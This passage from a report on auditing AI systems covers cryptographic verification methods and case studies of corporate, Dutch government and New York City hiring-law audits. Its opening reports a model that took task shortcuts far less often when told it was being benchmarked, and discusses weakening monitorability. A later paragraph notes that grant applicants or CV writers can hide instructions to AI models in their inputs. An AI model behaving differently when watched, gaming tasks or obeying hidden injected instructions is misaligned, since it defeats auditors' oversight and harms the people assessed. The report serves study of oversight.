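The other experiment used a task designed to tempt models into taking shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 took one in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions added that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The added line hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may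 be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

Awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and an auditor cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. A rough calculation shows how much evidence might be lost. As with the 300 renamed CVs, 300 independent tests without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 1%. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs and the auditor disregards all of those, 12 runs remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 22%. This is pessimistic, because a model that suspects a test may still behave normally, but the auditor cannot determine from the test results alone whether it did.

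Reading a model's written reasoning can help, since that is often where a model mentions that it may be in a test, but this source of evidence may be getting weaker too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Logs of real use are a useful complement, but they are outside-the-box evidence and the company controls them. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors could rule out material deception by a company only at the highest of their four assurance levels, which is not yet feasible.

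### Confirming a result without seeing the secret

The simplest way to let outsiders verify a model is to publish the data, the weights and everything else they need to repeat the training. A company with trade secrets or personal data will not do that. It could let a trusted third party look instead, but the company and the outsiders may not agree on one. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) also considered multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. They estimated that training one small image classifier this way, with protection against cheating, could require 5 petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees. They used commitments and zero-knowledge proofs instead.

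#### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment fixes a secret without revealing it. If the retailer's supplier wanted to commit to its model, it would work like this:

1. The supplier adds a long random number to the file of weights and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint.
2. It publishes the fingerprint, with the date, before the audit begins.
3. If a dispute arises, the supplier shows the file and the random number to a judge or another agreed person, who recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two.

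Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, and the supplier cannot find a different file with the same fingerprint. The random number protects secrets that outsiders might otherwise guess, such as a single line in a dataset.

A commitment by itself shows only that the secret file has not changed, not how the model behaves. Without a further tool, someone still has to see the file to check it.

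#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so no one else needs to see the file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists the three guarantees: an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds, a prover succeeds only if it has the secret information that makes the statement true, and the verifier learns only that such information exists.

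A common illustration of proof without disclosure uses two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, and then asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours can always tell, while someone who is bluffing is right half the time and would get through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The friend becomes confident that the balls differ without learning which one is red.

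The proofs used in audits need no such conversation. The prover publishes a short file that anyone can check later. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZKAudit, would apply to the retailer's supplier as follows:

1. The supplier publishes commitments to its training examples and uses public random numbers to set the order in which the model will see them.
2. It trains the model and produces proofs that each change to the weights followed from the committed data and the stated training method.
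3. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
4. The auditor sends a program, for example one that calculates men's and women's interview rates on a set of CVs.
5. The supplier runs the program privately and publishes the two rates, with a proof that they came from the committed model.
6. The auditor checks the proofs.

Much of the difficulty is arithmetic. The proof system handles whole numbers and has no ordinary division, so the prover must restate each division as an equation. To show that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, it proves that

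2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 7 divided by 2, b is 4 and r is 0, since 14 + 2 = 16 = 4 × 4 + 0. Training adjusts weights in very small steps, and earlier methods lost much of this detail because they always rounded down. Rounding to the nearest number improved the trained models' accuracy by up to 11%.

Audits with this system cost as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier, at cloud computing prices. Most of the expense comes from generating the proofs. For MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest numerical precision tested and 328.3 seconds at the highest. Even at the lowest precision, proving training steps for 10,000 images at that rate would take about five and a half days. Checking the proof for a single step took about a hundredth of a second.

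This is far from the scale of a frontier model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proofs of training as early prototypes, but also mentions a system that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or its data. That would suit a simple hiring model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters still required too much computation to be practical.

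A supplier can save money by proving only a sample of its answers. It commits to all of them, the auditor picks some at random, and the supplier proves that those came from the committed model. If 1% of the answers were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false answer 95% of the time. Random checks on real applications would also address the switch that Godinot and colleagues studied, because a supplier that replaced the committed model could not produce valid proofs for the new model's answers.

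#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer chip that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what is inside. An audit in an enclave could proceed like this:

1. The auditor and the supplier agree on the test program, and both check its code.
2. The enclave loads the program. The chip calculates a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called remote attestation.
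3. Both sides check the signature and the fingerprint. The supplier then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test questions.
4. The program confirms that the model matches the supplier's earlier commitment and runs the test.
5. Only the score leaves the enclave, with a signed record of the model and the test that produced it.

Unlike ZKAudit as described above, this arrangement can also keep the auditor's questions secret from the supplier, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for a particular test.

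*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes "attestable audits", a 2025 proposal that applies the idea to AI safety benchmarks. Outsiders can verify that a specific model took a specific test and that nobody changed the result, so they do not have to trust the auditor's staff or computers. The paper extends the method to software that assesses grant applications. This adds a difficulty, because applicants write the inputs and may hide instructions to the model in them. A recruitment tool that reads CVs faces the same risk. Attestation would confirm which model read a CV, but the model could still have followed an instruction hidden in it.

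| Tool | What the auditor can confirm | What the auditor has to trust | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model or data has not changed since a given date | The hash function | Says nothing about behaviour |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation on the committed model gave this result | The cryptography and the software that implements it | Too slow for very large models |
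| Secure enclave | An agreed program ran on this model and gave this result | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's security | A flaw in the chip could expose the secrets or allow false results |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others may want to recheck without trusting any hardware. It recommends sampling for systems that make decisions continuously, and enclaves where everyone involved is willing to trust the chip.

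### The choice of test

A proof can be valid even if the test behind it is poor. Suppose the supplier proves that its model selects women for interview at 85% of the rate for men on 5,000 CVs. The proof does not show whether those CVs resembled real applications, or whether interview rates were the right measure.

The training data raises a similar problem. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against tampered data, and it also reveals the model's architecture. If the retailer's recruiters undervalued women for ten years, the supplier could truthfully prove that it trained the model on those decisions. The proof also would not show how many other models the supplier trained and discarded, so soft manipulation remains possible unless the supplier registered its selection rule beforehand.

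Cryptography also does not prevent evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. An enclave can certify that a language model gave 300 harmless answers, but the model may answer differently in real use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics and criteria themselves, so that they don't just validate an approach the company selected.

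## Case reports: audits inside companies and public bodies

Auditors in a real organisation do not know in advance which models are flawed, unlike researchers who plant a flaw for an experiment. The auditors may also have to find out which systems exist, who runs them and whether anyone kept the documents. Reports of such audits can show whether a procedure is feasible, what it costs and what obstacles arise, but not that audits reduce harm, because they rarely include a similar organisation that was not audited. Some reports also come from people with ties to the audited organisation.

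### AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit in late 2021. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once.

A year earlier, AstraZeneca had published five principles for its use of data and AI, which should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A compliance document broke these down into more concrete statements, for example that teams should train AI systems on robust, inclusive datasets. AstraZeneca then commissioned a professional services firm, whose name is confidential, to assess how far the company had adopted the principles. The firm reviewed governance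 across the company and examined selected AI projects in depth.

The auditors had outside-the-box access. They read documents and interviewed staff, but they tested no models and reviewed no code or datasets. This surprised some employees. One said of the questions about assumptions and documentation, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less confidential material and can improve how a company builds its next systems. They concede that it cannot verify claims about the effects of systems that keep learning. At the retailer, such an audit would establish whether someone had recorded a definition of fairness and approved the launch, but not whether women got interviews at 80% of the men's rate.

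AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems the principles covered. Its internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to well-established methods. One manager insisted that his team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company settled on a list of capabilities with examples. The rules exclude a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis but cover an automated test that assigns patients to arms of a clinical trial.

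The list helped staff judge individual cases, but it did not produce an inventory of the company's AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to choose the projects for in-depth review. Nothing suggests that anyone hid a bad project, but the sample cannot show how typical the findings were.

AstraZeneca's business areas, which work independently, understood "risk" differently. Research staff, many of whom work with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi suggest checking compliance with laws and regulations the same way everywhere, but adapting the more open-ended examination of risks to each area. The company took over six months to write the principles and another year to introduce them, and parts of the organisation still did not know about the compliance document when the audit took place.

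Suppliers were another obstacle. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee said he had tried and failed to get it from the external partner. If a company applies its rules only to systems it builds itself, teams have a reason to outsource their most sensitive projects. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing procurement process.

Outcomes were hard to measure. The auditors assessed whether developers followed good practice and had suitable safeguards. They asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system is fair, because yes-or-no checklists can turn an audit into box-ticking. One auditor said the richest information came from follow-up questions. But answers to open questions are difficult to compare from one year to the next. Measuring outcomes is a problem beyond AstraZeneca too. *The emergence of artificial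 intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that private-sector audits tend to lack measures of success, reporting to outsiders and robust involvement of the people affected.

The audit changed how people at AstraZeneca worked even before it began. Managers discussed the principles with their teams, and business areas set up controls to demonstrate compliance. Some employees worried that preparing for the audit distracted from the purpose of the principles. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system behaved differently afterwards.

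### What the audit cost, and who paid for the research

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Mökander and Floridi call it "relatively light-touch" because it included no technical tests. About four full-time staff also worked on introducing AI governance during 2020 and 2021, which adds up to eight person-years. Most of the labour therefore went into setting up the governance that was audited, and a company that budgets only for the audit will badly underestimate the cost.

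These figures are rough and come from one large company. The European Commission estimated that certifying a single AI system under the EU AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or about 10% to 14% of its development cost. Critics considered this estimate too low. It is not directly comparable with AstraZeneca's figures, because AstraZeneca's audit covered company-wide governance as well as individual projects.

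AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctorate through a studentship administered by the University of Oxford, and he thanks the company in his thesis for three years of access and insights. Some of its employees commented on drafts of the article. A companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), has five authors, three of whom worked at AstraZeneca. Mökander and Floridi disclose the funding and acknowledge that researchers in this position may feel pressure to report what the company wants to hear. They agreed on boundaries with the company and checked employees' accounts against other sources. They are frank about obstacles, which makes those findings fairly credible. Their suggestion that businesses have clear incentives to conduct such audits calls for more caution, because it rests partly on a general estimate that fixing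 a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design.

### Two pilots in a research consortium

In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at individual systems. The team came from Volkswagen Group's machine learning research lab, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and two German universities. They developed their procedure by trying it out within etami, a consortium working on trustworthy AI.

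They divide a system's life into four phases: formalisation (deciding what the system is for and what it must do), data management, model management and deployment. In each phase, developers should write a specification before they build anything, document their work as they go and check the quality of that work. Every step has a named owner, and at critical points someone has to decide whether to continue and give reasons. After launch, the assessment of the system's impact continues with new data.

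The auditor first marks which steps to examine. The risk assessment then uses questions from the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which the team sorted by step. In the pilots, a spreadsheet filter was enough to select the relevant questions. If the user interface is in scope, for example, the auditor asks whether the developers explain the system's decisions to users and train them to use it properly. The auditor uses the answers to identify ethical concerns and recommends a remedy for each. The marked steps also show how much of the system the audit covered, just as software engineers report what share of a program their tests have run.

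In one pilot, auditors examined a system that recommends settings for a safety-related component, such as an electric motor that moves a heavy object. The system came from an unnamed first-tier supplier, not from Volkswagen. Engineers see a ranked list of settings, choose one and enter it by hand. The auditors worked with the product's owner, its lead machine learning developer and its lead interface designer.

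The system was almost ready for sale, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. The auditors left out data management, on the grounds that the older infrastructure behind it had already been scrutinised substantially. They found that the system did not log which setting the engineers chose, so nobody could tell whether the engineers were exercising judgement or just accepting the top recommendation. The auditors proposed keeping a log and running trials with the recommendations in a different order. If engineers still picked the first item when a better one was lower down, they were relying on the system too much. They also asked for documented thresholds for acceptable performance.

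The other pilot examined the vision system of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with daily tasks and rehabilitation. The software reads a patient's facial expression and stops the exercise if it detects pain. The project was too young to audit fully because its teams had not yet produced enough records about data and models. The auditors asked for precise specifications, version records and proof that the processing of patients' faces and movements complies with data protection law. They postponed questions about fairness until there was more evidence, so the pilot does not show whether the software recognises pain equally well in different patients.

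Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before they plan the audit. They also recommend starting early, because later the causes of a failure are harder to trace and compliance costs more. The pilots illustrate the first point well, but the article gives no hours or prices to support the claim about cost. Both auditees belonged to the consortium, and one of the authors worked at the Munich robotics institute that hosts the GARMI project. The pilots therefore show what the procedure can achieve with willing colleagues, and an auditee with something to hide could disclose much less.

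### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines the government's spending and policies for parliament and does not depend on fees from the bodies it audits. It developed a framework for auditing algorithms, from simple rules to machine learning, because the government had no set of basic requirements for them (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). The criteria cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls, such as limits on who can log in and change the software. All four areas include ethical questions.

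Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, two of the Court's auditors, describe the method in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The auditors read documents, interview staff and rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then grade the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means a high risk unless the context or another safeguard lowers it. Finally, they decide whether the algorithm meets the requirements and, if it does not, whether to record a formal shortcoming against the minister.

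In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms that the Dutch government was using. It chose them for their impact on people and businesses, their risk and the variety of their uses. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three met all the basic requirements. The table draws on this summary and on the Court's press release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

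| Public body | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Checks the regularity of benefit payments | Passed |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias |
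| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | Failed: unclear division of responsibility with the supplier |
| Identity data office | Assesses the quality of passport photos | Failed: unclear division of responsibility; could not verify the results itself |
| Enterprise agency | Helps decide on Covid-19 support for businesses | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
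| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

Six of the nine bodies did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This is an ordinary management failure that would matter for any software, and auditors can find it through documents and interviews. The Court found that the police had no check for bias, not that their forecasts were biased. Because the Court deliberately looked for algorithms with high impact and risk, three out of nine does not indicate a pass rate for the whole government.

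The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK jointly wrote a white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, as a manual for public auditors.

### The Dutch audits of 2025 and 2026

Algorithms are now part of the Court's annual audit. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the Dutch interior ministry to parliament, states that the Court was examining three algorithms that year, as in previous years. The bodies concerned already knew this three months before the results were due, so they had time to put their records in order.

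In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. At three audits a year, covering them all would take more than 140 years, although 167 were still experimental. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half the systems, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. The Court also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

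In May 2026, the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported on the profiles that Dutch Customs uses to select shipments of military goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The profiles are fairly simple rules that compare customs declarations with warning signs, and do not learn from data. *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) covers 50 risks. Customs met none of the standards for IT management and could not show that the profiles were effective.

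The Court examined a few profiles closely. Some had flagged one shipment or none in 2024. Another had the wrong settings, so all but one of its alerts were errors, and the remaining one led to no findings. A further profile produced 31 alerts, some of which Customs considered justified. Customs has a procedure for evaluating profiles against what inspectors find, but in the evaluations the Court saw, staff mainly counted alerts and inspections.

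For security reasons, the Court did not publish how the profiles work. The finance ministry's *Verzending vertrouwelijke brief over risicoprofielen Douane* (2026) shows that parliament received a confidential letter about them in August. An auditor with full access can thus publish a conclusion while protecting the details, but the public has to trust the auditor's interpretation of the evidence.

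The police did better in an audit of iTrechter, software that searches data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for patterns that may indicate crime. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, also from May 2026, covers 48 risks, most of which the police controlled fully or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year. The police had not carried out a legally required data protection assessment, but the Court found that the prosecutor's review reduced some of the same risks. However, the procedure did not address indirect discrimination, and the software was so outdated that it might fail beyond repair.

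The police motorway team, like Customs, did not track what its alerts led to. Officers decide which alerts to follow up, and nobody could say how many they had pursued or how many had produced a result. Without those records, an auditor can check whether the police approved a profile properly, but not whether it catches criminals or how often it leads officers to stop innocent drivers.

### What happened after the audits

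The state secretary for digitisation promised action in response to the 2022 audit, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with that promise. iTrechter had a better result four years later, but it is a different algorithm, so the result does not prove that the police improved.

Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report a clear shift towards responsible use of AI in the Dutch government, with much better privacy documentation at the bodies they audited. But they were assessing their own employer's work, and they give no before-and-after figures. They mention one organisation where a small team was trying to finish more than 50 data protection assessments. Repeating the 2022 audit with the same criteria would show whether controls had improved. To find out whether people were better off, researchers would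 also need to measure wrong decisions, ideally by auditing some bodies earlier than others and comparing their error rates.

The Dutch probation service used algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year to help assess whether people would reoffend, and judges used the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), justice ministry inspectors found that since 2018 one tool, Oxrec, had applied the formula for convicted people to suspects and vice versa. It also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners, did not take proper account of drug use and left out serious psychological problems. In most cases it underestimated the risk.

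After the inspection, the service stopped using the algorithms. Its director could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of them, but thought this very unlikely. The benefit of withdrawing a faulty tool depends on what replaces it. When the Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

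## Observation: audits of deployed systems and the record of audit laws

The organisations in the case reports gave auditors inside access. Uncommissioned auditors usually have only black-box access, but they can still measure how a deployed system treats people and repeat the audit later to see whether the company fixed anything. Some governments now require companies to commission audits, and these requirements have been in place long enough to examine their results.

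### Gender Shades and its sequel

In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify the face in a photograph as male or female, and they published the results as *Gender Shades* (2018). The standard photo collections of the time contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so a program could score well on them and still misclassify many people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each person's sex and skin type. They then compared error rates across four groups, using only black-box access to the programs.

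All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added programs from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
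| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions by then. Public naming seems to have worked. It may have worked because anyone could understand the result, customers could compare rivals on the same photographs, and the companies had received their figures before publication, which gave them time to prepare a fix. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that the improvement was not simply progress across the industry.

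The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, though. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors had used, so they could have improved more on formal portraits than on the pictures their customers submit.

### After the audit is published

Few audits have such a clear outcome. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) surveyed audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. An outside auditor can publish a finding but cannot make the company respond.

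Outsiders now audit language models in much the same way. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) adapted the old résumé experiment, changing the signs of race and sex in real applications for teaching jobs and asking several models to rate them. It found moderate differences by race and sex. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, most often with sources. Broadcasters have a stake in the subject, because the assistants draw on their reporting and compete for their audience. The companies have also replaced the models since, so the 45% figure is a baseline for repeat audits but weak evidence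 about today's products.

A single figure for a general-purpose model can also mislead when it averages over different uses, because the average may not describe any of them accurately. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers plan lessons with the same model that programmers use to write software.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Enforcement began in July 2023. The law requires employers to have an independent audit done each year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021).

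The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is the four-fifths threshold. The auditor repeats the calculation for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity.

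The city's rules include a sample audit of 2,571 applicants, which shows how much one selection can change these ratios. Only one ratio in the audit falls below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, against 52.2% of white men, a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women make up 0.7%. This is statistically defensible, but an auditor could follow the rules and omit the only ratio below 0.8. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

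Many tools give candidates a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio between the two shares is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. The published audit would not reveal this. Gerchick and colleagues argue more generally that the required measures do not reflect how employers use the tools.

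The law also sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, states that employers do not have to take any specific action under it whatever the audit finds, although other laws still forbid discrimination. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still fully comply with Local Law 144.

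### Why nobody can interpret a missing audit

The law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

If the retailer hired in New York, gave the model's score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 60%, and never let the score overrule the recruiter, the model would fall outside the law. A rival that used the same model with the weights reversed would need an audit. Applicants to both companies and researchers cannot see the weights.

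Wright and colleagues tested whether job applicants could find employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Students who found nothing had often clicked through well over a dozen pages.

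It would be natural to conclude that 373 employers were breaking the law, but the data do not support that. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations when an audit or notice is missing:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is outside the law's scope.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and is holding it back.
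- It notifies candidates by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are lawful and some are not, but outsiders cannot tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

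The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and the law was only a few months old. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send to applicants. These limitations do not affect the main point, because a search of every employer in the city would have the same difficulty.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The penalty can reach $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a continuing violation, while a discrimination suit could cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 might help the person suing. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, but only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports did. This pattern would be expected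 if employers publish mainly good results, though Wright and colleagues note that it does not prove they do.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. However, according to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

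In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure and the 9 of 386 count different things. One audit can contain many ratios (the city's sample has 23), and a single low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. All the low ratios concerned ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

Some of the figures have little to do with hiring. About one report in six used test data, which the rules allow when real cases are too few. DCWP has set no requirements for such data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit could not measure how the tool scored real applicants. The rules also let several employers pool data from real applications, and readers often could not tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that had posted the report.

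Missing data is a bigger problem still. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants and had to leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a ratio. If *s* of *a* known applicants in a group were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

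The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, if another 50 applicants did not state their sex, the women's rate could be as low as 40/150 (27%) or as high as 90/150 (60%). Dividing these rates by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, instead of the single figure of 0.8.

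On this basis, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these are extreme cases. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28%, which is still large for documents that some vendors cite as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

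The audits also contain plain mistakes and inconsistencies. An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had chosen a different group for comparison. One auditor issued "passed" verdicts against various standards, even for tools where most applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. They could not find a 2024 successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit each year for as long as the employer uses the tool. Other employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.

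### Who checks the audits

DCWP does not approve auditors. An auditor must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. Beyond that, anyone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" qualifies. Enforcement has depended mostly on complaints, so it has relied on applicants to notice when an audit is missing, even though they may not know the tool exists.

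In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the agency, DCWP, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that the administration which passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise, and that it had received few complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reported two complaints, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

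The Comptroller's review, published in December 2025, covered the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The reviewers phoned the city's 311 helpline, which DCWP tells the public to use, and 75% of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. There may have been only two complaints partly because others did not get through. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

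This comparison is the clearest evidence that the supervisor matters as much as the law. Both teams had the same public documents and rules, but one found 17 times as many possible violations. These remain unconfirmed because the Comptroller does not rule on individual employers.

DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, including live demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller pressed it to do more of these investigations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the agency has since gained a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decision-making is among the agency's priorities, along with prices and subscriptions.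 The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The audits examined so far date from the earlier period of weaker enforcement, and repeating the Comptroller's check would show whether the new resources have made a difference.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

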